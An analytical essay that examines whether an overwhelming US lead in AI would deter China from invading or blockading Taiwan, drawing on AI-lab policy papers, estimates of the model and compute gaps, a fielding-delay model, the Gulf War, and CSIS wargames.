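# Would a Decisive US Lead in AI Deter China from Moving on Taiwan?

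## What is the claim, and who makes it?

Taiwan is an island of about 23 million people, roughly 130 kilometres off the Chinese coast. It has its own elected government, currency and armed forces. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled the mainland since 1949 and has never ruled Taiwan, but it claims the island as part of China and reserves the right to take it by force. Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States, which might fight to defend it, so the island is the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China.

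Since 2024, several prominent people in the American AI industry have argued that the United States should build an overwhelming lead over China in AI, partly to deter aggression and let Washington negotiate from strength. Applied to Taiwan, the argument is that China's leaders would see they could not win a war and would leave the island alone.

### Taiwan's status and the American position

Under the status quo, Taiwan governs itself without formal independence, and Beijing claims it as part of China. This arrangement dates from the Chinese civil war. The Nationalists, who lost, moved their government to Taiwan in 1949 and kept the name Republic of China, which is still the state's official name. Only about a dozen countries recognise it. Taipei has never declared a separate Taiwanese state, and Beijing treats such a declaration as grounds for war. A Chinese law of 2005 provides for "non-peaceful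 means" if Taiwan secedes or if the chances of peaceful unification run out.

Washington moved its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979. It "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, a verb American diplomats chose because it stops short of agreement. That year Congress also passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which provides for arms sales to the island and for maintaining the American capacity to resist an attack on it, but does not oblige the United States to fight. Successive administrations have mostly declined to say in advance whether they would. Under this practice, known as strategic ambiguity, Beijing has to reckon with American intervention, and Taipei cannot count on American help if it brings on a war by declaring independence. This complicates the argument that an AI lead would deter China, because the lead would belong to the United States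 and would protect Taiwan only to the extent that Beijing expects Washington to use it there.

China also has more than one way to attack. In an invasion, China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) would have to carry a large force across the strait, land it and keep it supplied. In a blockade, it would cut off sea and air traffic to the island, which imports nearly all its fuel, and wait. Lesser forms of coercion include air and naval patrols close to the island, cyberattacks, trade bans, customs inspections of passing ships, and perhaps the seizure of a small outlying island. Better American weapons would help more against some of these than others. US forces could use them against an invasion fleet, whose crossing would clearly succeed or fail. In a blockade, the United States might have to decide whether to fire first, and it might not consider any single act of lesser coercion worth a war.

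### Denial, punishment and assurance

Deterrence means persuading a state not to do something it would otherwise do. Deterrence by denial convinces the attacker that the attack would fail; for Taiwan, that means mines, missiles and submarines able to sink an invasion fleet. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with harm that outweighs whatever it would gain, such as sanctions, the loss of seaborne oil or strikes on the mainland. Both depend on assurance, a believable promise that a state which refrains from attacking will not be harmed anyway. If Beijing thought it would lose Taiwan for good whether it attacked or not, threats would do much less to deter it.

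A crude inequality shows how the three fit together. Suppose Beijing attacks only if

p × V − C > S

where p is its estimate of the chance of success, V the value it puts on taking Taiwan, C the cost it expects from the war, and S the value of holding off, including wherever it thinks waiting will lead. Denial lowers p, punishment raises C and assurance raises S.

A decisive AI lead is an advantage in AI large enough that the side behind could not expect to win a war against the side ahead. Such a US lead pushes p, China's chance of winning, towards zero. At p = 0 the condition becomes −C > S, so Beijing would fight only if holding off looked worse than losing a war. Most governments, most of the time, would not see it that way, but a leadership that believed its survival depended on Taiwan might. The lead could also lower S if Beijing thought it would lead to the permanent loss of Taiwan.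 So even a lead that made a Chinese victory impossible might not deter Beijing without some assurance about Taiwan's future.

### What the advocates expect a lead to do

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, makes the most detailed military case in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems about as capable as people at mental work, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. He argues that whoever had superintelligence first could use millions or billions of automated scientists to do decades of military research in a few years. Robot factories would then produce the resulting weapons in quantities no rival could match.

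Aschenbrenner's historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition beat the fourth-largest army in the world in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He attributes this to a technological edge of 20 to 30 years and argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great an advantage. He also thinks the leader could probably destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they were used.

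The Gulf War is good evidence that better technology can make a war very one-sided, but it is evidence against the claim that such an advantage deters an opponent. The coalition spent months assembling its forces in plain sight and gave Iraq a deadline to leave Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed and fought. Either he misjudged the gap, or he saw it and preferred war to retreat. Anyone who argues that China would not try to take Taiwan because the United States would win has to explain why Beijing would neither misjudge the gap nor choose war anyway.

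Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar military effect. He calls the AI he expects within a few years "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he imagines 100 million such geniuses, with ten million assigned to military strategy, ten million to drone manufacture, ten million to weapons research and so on. He writes that a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. He offers no calculation for this, and the comparison assumes that the geniuses' work has already become equipment in soldiers' hands.

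Advocates differ in emphasis on what the leader should do with its advantage. Aschenbrenner had already written about an American-led coalition of democracies when Amodei proposed a fuller plan for one, which he called an "entente", in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Mateusz quotes the passage at length in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025). Under the plan, a group of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up its AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting "robust military superiority" as a stick and a share in AI's benefits as a carrot. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and be better off accepting the bargain than fighting a "superior foe". Amodei hoped that this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell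 and democracies had the upper hand.

Aschenbrenner is more specific about timing. He argues that once it is clear the United States will decisively win the race to superintelligence, Washington should offer China noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for a regime that limits the spread of dangerous AI. He says China would accept because "they'll know they won't win" that race. For the Taiwan argument to hold, Beijing would also have to conclude that it could not win a war close to its own coast, whether by invasion or by blockade.

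The word "deterrent" comes from Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May. It contrasts two futures. In the good one, Washington has stopped chip smuggling and prevented Chinese companies from using data centres abroad or training their models on the outputs of American ones. In that future, American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, and the "overwhelming AI advantage is a powerful deterrent to aggression". In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Anthropic also presents the lead as a prerequisite for "favorable terms" with authoritarian states and as leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

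The line about deterrence closes a paragraph that is mostly about cyber defence. Anthropic doesn't explain how the deterrence would work or which kind of aggression it means. The company also competes with Chinese AI developers and stands to gain from the restrictions it recommends, so the claim needs independent support.

Anthropic also expects an ongoing contest, with no point at which one side has conclusively won, while Aschenbrenner's deal depends on both sides recognising that somebody has won. If Anthropic is right, there may never be a clear moment to make the offer, and Beijing could always tell itself that the gap would close.

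### Where Taiwan comes in

These claims concern aggression or rivalry in general. When the advocates mention Taiwan, it is mostly in other contexts. *2028* describes it as one of the democracies whose companies built the advanced chip industry. *Policy on the AI Exponential* does not mention it.

Aschenbrenner treats Taiwan as a flashpoint. He writes that the Chinese Communist Party sees taking the island as its destiny, notes that forecasts of AGI and of China's readiness to invade both cluster around 2027, and compares Taiwan's place in the chip supply to Berlin's position if most uranium had been there in 1960. But he places this danger in the years before anyone has won, when he expects strong incentives to strike first. He doesn't say that a decisive US lead would remove the danger, and he doesn't mention the island in his proposed deal.

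Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, comes closest to making the claim. He writes that autonomous drones "would likely be key to defending Taiwan", gives high priority to helping Taiwan against cyberattacks, and argues that democracies must "match and outclass" autocracies militarily, so that a coalition with predominance in AI could defend itself and contain them. This is recognisably deterrence by denial, and it usefully names a specific weapon. But Amodei is arguing for arming democracies, and he does not predict how Beijing would respond.

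None of these authors, then, argues outright that a decisive AI lead would keep China from moving on Taiwan. The argument has to be a reconstruction, and it is fair to them to say so, since a weakness in it may be a weakness in something they never claimed. It seems to need six premises:

1. **A large lead is attainable.** The United States can get far enough ahead in AI, and stay there long enough, for the gap to matter in a war.
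2. **The lead becomes fielded capability.** American forces can use it in combat, as opposed to its sitting in the best models in a laboratory.
3. **Beijing perceives it.** China's leaders learn of the advantage and believe what they learn.
4. **Beijing then judges an attack hopeless.** This has to cover the kinds of attack that China might really choose, at a level of cost and risk that it would refuse to bear.
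5. **The transition period is survivable.** China does not attack between the point when people expect a decisive lead and the point when it exists in fielded forces.
6. **Washington uses the lead with restraint and offers terms that Beijing can believe.** Holding off then looks better to Beijing than fighting.

The advocates give some support for the early premises. On the second, Anthropic asserts that a government controlling a new model could field a new capability in targeting or drone swarms "in weeks, not years". This is more plausible for software on existing drones than for ships or missile stocks. On the third, the company quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who, after the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, compared China to someone sharpening swords while the other side mounts a Gatling gun. This shows that an American advance can be noticed in China,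 but one analyst's alarm about hacking doesn't show how the Chinese leadership would judge a war.

The sixth premise is hard to reconcile with some of what the advocates want. Aschenbrenner would guarantee noninterference, but Amodei wants democratic intelligence services to be able "to disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he raises the possibility that autocracy will prove unacceptable once AI is powerful enough. A Chinese official who read both would have some reason to doubt the guarantee.

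This breakdown follows Mateusz, who complained in a May 2025 piece for the research group Convergence Analysis that advocates of racing treat several separate claims as one. He distinguishes four claims: that some AI technology could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment, and that racing for it is the best policy even after rivals react. In an extreme case, those reactions could include a pre-emptive Chinese strike.

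He mainly doubts the third. "Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an edge large enough for "complete world domination", and Mateusz points out that far stronger powers often fail to impose their will. The United States, for example, did not get the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq. This seems right, but it is a weaker objection to the Taiwan argument than to the programme he is criticising. To deter an invasion, the United States would have to make one difficult military operation look certain to fail, not remake or rule China. Mateusz himself allows for a lesser advantage, which would greatly improve the American chance of winning a war with China but would not let Washington dictate terms, and that might be enough to deter an invasion.

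The first four premises must all hold, or the lead adds nothing to deterrence. The fifth and sixth concern ways in which pursuing or holding the lead could make an attack more likely. If each of the six had a 90 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the whole argument would have about a 53 per cent chance. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that an argument can sound convincing at every step and still be almost as likely to fail as to hold. The 53 per cent would be the chance that the argument works as stated, not the chance of peace, since China has so far not invaded the main island even without a decisive US lead in AI to deter it. The relevant question is how much a lead would add to Beijing's existing reasons for caution.

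### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, attacked the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024) for reasons unrelated to Taiwan. He argues that if the West races for AGI, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. Since researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, whichever side builds it first will probably lose control of it. He calls this a "suicide race" because both countries would be ruined as soon as either one finished. He wants each country to develop AI systems it can control, under binding national safety standards, and to hold back AGI until developers can give quantitative guarantees about it.

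If Tegmark is right, the Taiwan argument fails before its first premise, because the United States would not possess the AI that was supposed to deter China. How much of the argument this objection affects depends on how advanced the AI must be. Better sensors and planning software may count as controllable tools in his sense, as he says today's military AI does. But he also supports a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which could rule out some of the drones. The superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's account is plainly not a controllable tool.

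One reply, from a commenter called Noosphere89 on the forum where Tegmark posted the essay, is that people like Amodei may simply fear something else more: permanent authoritarian rule, which they may think likelier than losing control of AI. Tegmark answered that this would not help. Even someone who held that view would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it, and both countries could carry on with controllable AI under the existing nuclear stand-off. Another commenter put the disagreement as a product:

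P(lasting authoritarianism) = P(lasting authoritarianism, given that humans keep control) × P(humans keep control)

The two camps could agree on the first factor and differ only on the second. That seems to describe at least part of the dispute, and facts about Taiwan or the PLA will not resolve it.

The advocates answer that a lead gives the leader time to be cautious. Aschenbrenner accepts that the arrival of superintelligence will be dangerous and that the leader may have to stop for six months in the middle of it to work on safety, which a country could do with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. He also thinks a treaty would not hold while the technology was moving so fast, because either side could win everything by cheating. A commenter asked Tegmark what he would do if China plainly refused to cooperate, which is a hard question for his position.

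But the safety margin exists only if the United States gets ahead. If its attempt provokes an equal Chinese effort, as Tegmark expects, the likely result is the close race that both he and Aschenbrenner fear. In early 2025, Mateusz found little sign that China's leaders were pursuing AGI as a route to domination, and worried that an openly declared American project would change their minds. The reply to Tegmark therefore depends on the same premise as the Taiwan argument, that the United States can gain a large lead and keep it while China tries to close it.

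## How large and lasting a lead would be needed?

An American lead over China in AI could mean that American companies have better models, that they have more computing power, or that American forces have AI-enabled weapons and software that Chinese forces lack. People often conflate these because computing power helps to produce good models, and good models may help to produce good weapons. Only weapons and software that American forces have already deployed would stop an invasion fleet, but advocates of an American lead nearly always measure it in months or years of model progress.

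They also differ on the size of the lead. Anthropic names 12 to 24 months, Amodei three years, and Aschenbrenner one to three years. But in Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner adds that "mere months" could be decisive if AI takes over AI research and progress becomes explosive. A few months might then separate a system about as capable as a person from one far more capable than any person. He suggests that hacking by the first such systems might be enough to win, before anyone had built new weapons in large numbers.

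The sizes differ largely because the assumed speeds differ. A lead in time is worth only as much as changes during it:

effective lead = fielded lead × speed of progress

Speed here means the number of years of ordinary military progress made in one calendar year. Aschenbrenner imagines the military progress of the twentieth century happening in less than a decade, a speed of a little over ten. At a speed of ten, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which is the lead he says the American-led coalition had in the Gulf War. A one-year lead equals only ten. At a speed of one, a two-year lead would rarely decide a war. Amodei's comparison of Marines with medieval swordsmen, taken literally, would require about five centuries of progress in three years.

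So no single number of months is enough in itself. The debate about whether the United States could safely slow its own AI development is similarly vague. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the proposed policies seemed to imply that a larger lead was always better. Deterrence at least has a test in principle, since the lead must be large enough to make a particular attack fail. The advocates have not tried to work out how large a lead would meet that test for Taiwan.

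### The gap in models

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, meaning the time since the best American models were only about as good as the best Chinese model is now.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of many tests. The lag was six months under a stricter standard that required the open model to score higher than the older closed model outright. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so the figure is a reasonable proxy for the gap between the two countries, though not a direct measurement of it. Epoch also warned that it might understate the lag, because open models do worse on private tests and leading American companies do not always release their best work.

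Estimates of the gap depend heavily on whether the tests are public or private. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only two months behind. It scored 90 per cent on a well-known set of hard science questions, close to the 96 per cent scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, it scored 44 per cent, while GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, knowingly or not. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's estimate of four months, it roughly agrees with CAISI's estimate of eight.

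The lag in hacking, the most directly military skill tested in public, was shorter by mid-2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two kinds of trial and reported the results that July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI cautioned that the result did not show whether Chinese developers could repeat the large jump that two American models had made in April.

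The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* provided a partial answer the same month. Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. Given 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. In October, the newest leading open model, GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months on cyber tests, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

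The gap may since have grown. In late November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put it at up to nine months, though this is more a projection than a measurement. The estimate came after Washington restricted the renting of advanced chips in Asian data centres and American companies made their models harder to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also suggests that release dates may understate the true lead by about two months, because American companies often keep their strongest models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

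The US lead may look much smaller to Chinese readers. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A 3 per cent gap in scores and a lag of half a year can both be correct, because a model from six months ago may score almost as well on a test where the newest models are already close to the maximum score.

Most of these estimates fall between four and nine months, below the low end of Anthropic's range. None of the tests covers finding submarines, keeping a landing force supplied or planning an air campaign with bad information, so the gap in military uses of AI could be wider or narrower than the general one.

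### What the advantage in computing power buys

The American advantage in computing power is far larger. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which China's Huawei produces 4 per cent as much AI computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chris McGuire published the same figures at the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. Anthropic also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls. ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories already have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones.

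These ratios measure different things. The Huawei figure compares two companies' yearly output. It excludes other Chinese chipmakers, American chips smuggled into China, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. On the American side, it excludes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. The 11-fold figure is a forecast that depends on a change of policy. The 16-fold figure counts rented chips and comes closest to what the developers can use.

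A 16-fold advantage sounds overwhelming, but by the institute's estimate it should produce a lead of only about 13 months. Each further step in ability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a large ratio turns into a modest lead in time. Sixteen is four doublings. If every doubling buys the same amount of time, then

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

An 11-fold advantage would then give a lead of about 11 months, slightly below Anthropic's range. A 24-month lead would require about a 170-fold advantage, and Amodei's three years would require more than a 2,000-fold advantage. This extrapolates a rough estimate well beyond its data. The extrapolation would also fail if AI began to do much of the work of improving AI, because the leader's advantage would then compound, as Anthropic expects. Without that feedback, export controls on chips probably could not produce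 the larger leads that the advocates describe.

Aschenbrenner expected computing power to be a weaker American advantage than it has been so far. In 2024 he thought that electricity, more than chips, would limit the largest data centres, and that China could build more power stations. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that it still lacks the advanced chips and memory to use that power for computing, and the Huawei figures support her. If Chinese factories learned to make good chips in quantity, China's larger electricity supply would become an advantage. The American lead in computing power therefore depends on China remaining unable to make those chips, a problem it is spending heavily to solve, and on America's own supply of chips, which mostly come from Taiwan.

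### From a model to a weapon

Suppose American developers reach some level of AI, and Chinese developers reach it L months later. Each country then needs time to turn it into equipment that its forces can use. The American advantage in the field is

fielded lead = model lead + (China's fielding delay − US fielding delay)

A two-year US lead in AI models would shrink to 18 months after the six-month safety pause that Aschenbrenner thinks might be necessary. If the United States needs 60 months to field a new weapon and China needs 48, the US lead in fielded weapons would be 18 + (48 − 60), or 6 months. These fielding times are assumptions chosen to illustrate the calculation.

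| Illustrative case | Model lead (months) | US delay | China's delay | Fielded lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New missiles or drones | 18 | 60 | 48 | 6 |
| The same, if the US is the faster to field | 18 | 48 | 60 | 30 |
| The same as the first case, with a model lead near today's | 7 | 60 | 48 | −5 |
| The same as the first case, after China steals the model | 0 | 60 | 48 | −12 |
| Cyber tools | 18 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
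| AI-run factories in the US only | 18 | 24 | 48 | 42 |

A negative number means China fields the weapon first, despite having worse models. With the current model lead, the outcome depends more on the two countries' procurement systems than on their AI industries.

The formula treats fielding as a single date, which overstates the leader's advantage. Having the first squadron of a new drone six months early matters little if building enough drones for a war takes three more years. China might also copy a weapon after seeing it, or find a cheap way to counter it, without matching the AI that designed it.

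Cyber tools avoid most of the delay because they are software. Copying them requires no factory, and an operator can use a new model on the day it arrives. Anthropic's estimate that fielding takes only weeks is most believable for these tools. Even so, attackers often need months to get inside a military network before they can damage it. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair the weak points first, so a cyber lead that comes quickly may not last long.

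A trailing country can also do serious damage with the AI it has. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. Taiwan's hospitals and power companies would have to defend against attacks of that skill however far ahead the best American model was.

Ships, missiles and drones need designs, tests, money from Congress, production lines, stocks of parts and trained crews. Better AI could speed up the design and perhaps some of the testing, but it would do less to relieve shortages of shipyard workers or rocket motors. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that major American weapons programmes now expect to take almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first usable capability, so 60 months is optimistic for anything large.

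### How fast do the two armed forces adopt AI?

Replicator was an American attempt to go much faster. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to offset China's advantage in numbers. When the deadline passed in August 2025, press reports put the total in the hundreds. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the systems were unreliable and that others cost too much or took too long to build in quantity. The Pentagon had also struggled to find software that could control large numbers of drones from different makers. Better AI might well have solved the software problem, but it would have helped less with production, and several of the designs already existed when the programme began.

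Software can also be slow to deploy when it has to work with old equipment. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage, and made it a permanent programme only in 2023. Engineers had to label images, connect sensors and persuade commanders to use the results. Once a system like that is running, they can replace its model with a better one fairly quickly.

These peacetime records may overstate the delay in an emergency. Ukraine went from making a few thousand drones in 2022 to well over a million in 2024, because it was fighting for survival and its soldiers accepted crude equipment that they could improve every few weeks. The United States could presumably speed up too if it feared an imminent attack on Taiwan, but so could China, which makes most of the world's small commercial drones and many of the motors and batteries in other countries' drones.

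There is less evidence on China's fielding delay. Anthropic says that the PLA is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, but Replicator showed that a purchase does not prove a working capability. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts and found that the experts worried about poor data, weak networks and sensors, and the difficulty of testing and trusting AI systems. The PLA has also not fought a war since 1979, so its planners have little recent combat data. These weaknesses suggest a longer fielding delay than the American one, although China's industrial strength suggests a shorter one. The sign of the term in brackets is therefore uncertain, and reversing it in the table changes the fielded lead from 6 months to 30.

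The AI-run robot factories that Aschenbrenner expects could change this calculation much more. If the United States had them first, its fielding delay would fall while China's stayed long, and the fielded lead would exceed the model lead. The last row of the table shows this case, which is probably the advocates' best answer to the problem of delay.

But people would have to build the first robot factories with today's industry, and China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots each year. If it took three or four years to build a large robot industry using American AI, China might have comparable AI by then, and more machinery to apply it to. So the argument about factories depends on either a long US lead in AI models or very fast industrial growth. Aschenbrenner expects both, so his argument is consistent with his assumptions.

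### The Gulf War again

Even a large fielded lead might not be decisive by itself. Aschenbrenner calls the technological difference in the Gulf War "utterly and completely decisive". The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in every 3,000, a result that the military scholar Stephen Biddle also considered extraordinary, but in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) he argued that technology produced it only in combination with Iraqi mistakes.

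Part of his evidence is that coalition units with very different equipment all did well. Some US Marines attacked in 1960s-design tanks and thinly armoured vehicles, yet broke through Iraqi positions with losses about as light as those of army units in the newest tanks. If technology alone explained the result, the Marines should have suffered much heavier losses.

Biddle then looked at how the Iraqis fought. Many crews heaped loose sand in front of their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand did not stop American shells, and it showed gunners where to aim. Iraqi commanders often failed to post guards far enough forward to warn of an attack, so American units surprised them. Biddle also used computer simulations of the battle of 73 Easting, in which an American cavalry regiment destroyed a large Republican Guard force within hours. With American technology unchanged, American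 losses rose sharply if the Iraqis defended themselves competently. Losses also rose if the Iraqis made the same mistakes but the Americans lacked their newer technology. On this account, advanced weapons are much more effective against an enemy who makes serious mistakes than against one who makes few.

An invasion of Taiwan across the strait would be one of the hardest operations any military has tried, and an inexperienced PLA could make many errors that American forces could exploit with better technology. Biddle was also writing about land battles, where troops can dig in and hide. Ships crossing open water can't dig in, so better sensors and missiles may matter more at sea than they did in the desert.

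But the Iraqi army is a poor guide to how the PLA would perform. Chinese officers have studied the Gulf War for more than three decades and reorganised much of their force in response to it. Expecting an AI lead to reproduce the American victory of 1991 means assuming that the PLA is incompetent as well as that US forces are superior, and Beijing is unlikely to share the first assumption. A lead large enough to defeat a badly led PLA may therefore be too small to convince Chinese leaders, who expect their forces to be well led, that they would lose.

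### How long would it last?

Any lead also gives the trailing country something to copy. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Chinese companies can also buy older training data at a fraction of the price, read published research and repeat methods that American companies have already proved. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after the cycling tactic, and estimates that without it China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. The US would have roughly the 12-month lead Anthropic describes if Washington and the American companies stopped nearly all drafting.

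Leading American companies have made some progress against distillation. They now hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training, and Anthropic says early evidence shows a fall of 90 to 99 per cent in the data that distillers collect. But it expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. Resellers in China offer access to American models through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect programming work, because customers have to see the code and many of the actions a model takes to produce it. Programming is the skill most useful for building the next model.

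Theft could end the model lead at once. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that American laboratories had such weak security that China could easily steal their main discoveries, some of which a researcher could explain in an hour-long call. If spies stole a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the system, China would need chips to run the copy but would not need to train its own model. With a sixteenth of America's computing power, it could run about six million of Amodei's geniuses against 100 million in the United States. The United States would still have a real advantage, but a much smaller one than if China had no such AI.

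Secrecy would slow the copying, because a model that a company keeps to itself is harder to distil, but such a model also earns less money and does less for the wider economy. The armed forces would face the same trade-off with a new weapon, since exercises that prepared them to use it would also let Chinese observers learn how it worked.

Even if nobody stole anything, the effective lead would shrink as technological progress slowed. When progress is ten times faster than usual, a two-year lead is worth 20 years of ordinary military progress. Once the easy discoveries run out and progress slows towards its usual speed, China reaches the same plateau two years later. The United States could stay exactly two years ahead throughout and still lose most of its military advantage, because its lead would then be worth only two years of ordinary progress.

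Beijing has claimed Taiwan since 1949, and it can wait for an American lead to fade. In the inequality from the previous section, a temporary lead lowers p, China's chance of winning now. It also raises S, the value of holding off, if Chinese leaders expect better odds later. Both changes favour peace while the lead lasts, which might be long enough for something to change in Beijing or Taipei. But if the lead peaked in 2029 and had largely gone by 2034, China's leaders could reconsider an invasion then, perhaps with a larger navy and their own version of whatever capability had deterred them.

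## What do Taiwan wargames say about better technology?

How much an AI lead could add to deterrence depends on how a war over Taiwan would go without one. If an invasion would probably fail anyway, a lead can only make failure more certain. The best public evidence on how it would go comes from wargames, in which people play the two sides of an imagined war under fixed rules.

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports the fullest public wargame of an invasion. It covers 24 runs of a Chinese landing set in 2026. No run gave either side a lead in AI, but several varied the quality of weapons, pilots and defences, and those runs give some idea of where better technology would help.

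### How an analytic wargame works

Each turn of the CSIS game covered about three and a half days, and most runs lasted about six turns. Players decided where to land troops, which bases to bomb and when to commit their ships. Every run used the same written rules, rather than an umpire's opinion, to determine the results of those decisions.

The designers based their rules for how fast China could put troops ashore on the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands. They had less history to draw on for missiles, so they combined estimates of how well each weapon works. For example, a warship fires two interceptors at an incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting it. The chance that at least one hits is 1 − 0.3², or 91 per cent. After misfires, guidance failures and the ship's last-ditch defences, an average of only 5.6 per cent of subsonic anti-ship missiles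 reached their targets.

The team first played a base scenario with the assumptions it thought most likely, then changed some of them and played again. The game is better at showing which assumptions the result depends on than at predicting the result. The share of runs that China lost is not an estimate of its chance of losing a real war, because the team chose which assumptions to change.

Advanced AI would be hard to add to a game like this, because no past war has had it on only one side and nobody has test results for weapons that don't exist yet. A designer could write a rule that AI doubles the accuracy of American missiles, but the game would then show only the effect of doubled accuracy, not whether AI would produce it. Even real test results can mislead. Before the Vietnam War, tests suggested that the AIM-7, an American air-to-air missile, would hit 71 per cent of the time, but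 in combat it hit 9 per cent of the time.

### An invasion in 2026

Every run began with a Chinese bombardment that destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours. Chinese ships then surrounded the island, and tens of thousands of troops began to cross. In the three runs of the base scenario, Taiwanese soldiers held the invaders near the beaches while American submarines, bombers and fighters, often with Japanese help, sank at least 90 per cent of the large ships carrying troops and supplies.

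| Scenario | Result for China | US aircraft lost | US ships lost | Chinese ships lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Two defeats and one stalemate going against it | 270 | 17 | 138 |
| Pessimistic for the US | Mostly stalemates, some defeats, no victories | 484 | 14 | 113 |
| Optimistic for the US | Quick defeat | 200 | 8 | 129 |
| Taiwan fights alone | Victory after ten weeks | 0 | 0 | 34 |

These losses are averages, except in the last row, which describes a single run. There were 18 or 19 pessimistic runs (the report's appendix and main text differ). The PLA did not take Taipei in any of them, but three ended with Chinese forces holding ports and airports in the south and the fighting trending in their favor.

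China was doing so badly that the designers built a special scenario, called Ragnarok, to find out how it could win against American intervention. In this scenario, Japan stayed neutral and kept American aircraft off its bases, and the designers assumed that China could neutralise American bombers. China won, and the United States lost four aircraft carriers, 43 cruisers and destroyers and 15 submarines.

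On CSIS's assumptions, an invasion in 2026 would probably fail even if the United States had no decisive lead in AI. Classified American games have reportedly gone much worse for the United States. Cancian and colleagues suggest that this is because official designers often want to expose weaknesses, and because many of their games cover only the first few days, before reinforcements arrive. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, so Chinese planners could be more optimistic about an invasion than CSIS was.

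### What decided the outcome

The designers concluded that a successful defence needed Taiwanese resistance, prompt American entry, the use of bases in Japan, and plenty of long-range anti-ship missiles. An AI lead would affect some of these much more than others.

If Taiwan did not resist, nothing the United States did would matter. In some runs, sabotage or Chinese disinformation stopped Taiwan from moving troops between regions in the first few days, which helped the PLA expand its beachhead. Better cyber defence might prevent some of that disruption. It would do less to help an army that had filled only 81 per cent of its positions in 2020, and it would make no difference if the government had decided to surrender.

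The US president decides whether and when the US enters the war. When US forces waited two weeks to fight, China got many more troops ashore before it began to lose ships in large numbers. AI might give earlier or clearer warning of an attack, but preparations for an invasion on this scale would be hard to hide anyway, and a president with good warning could still hesitate.

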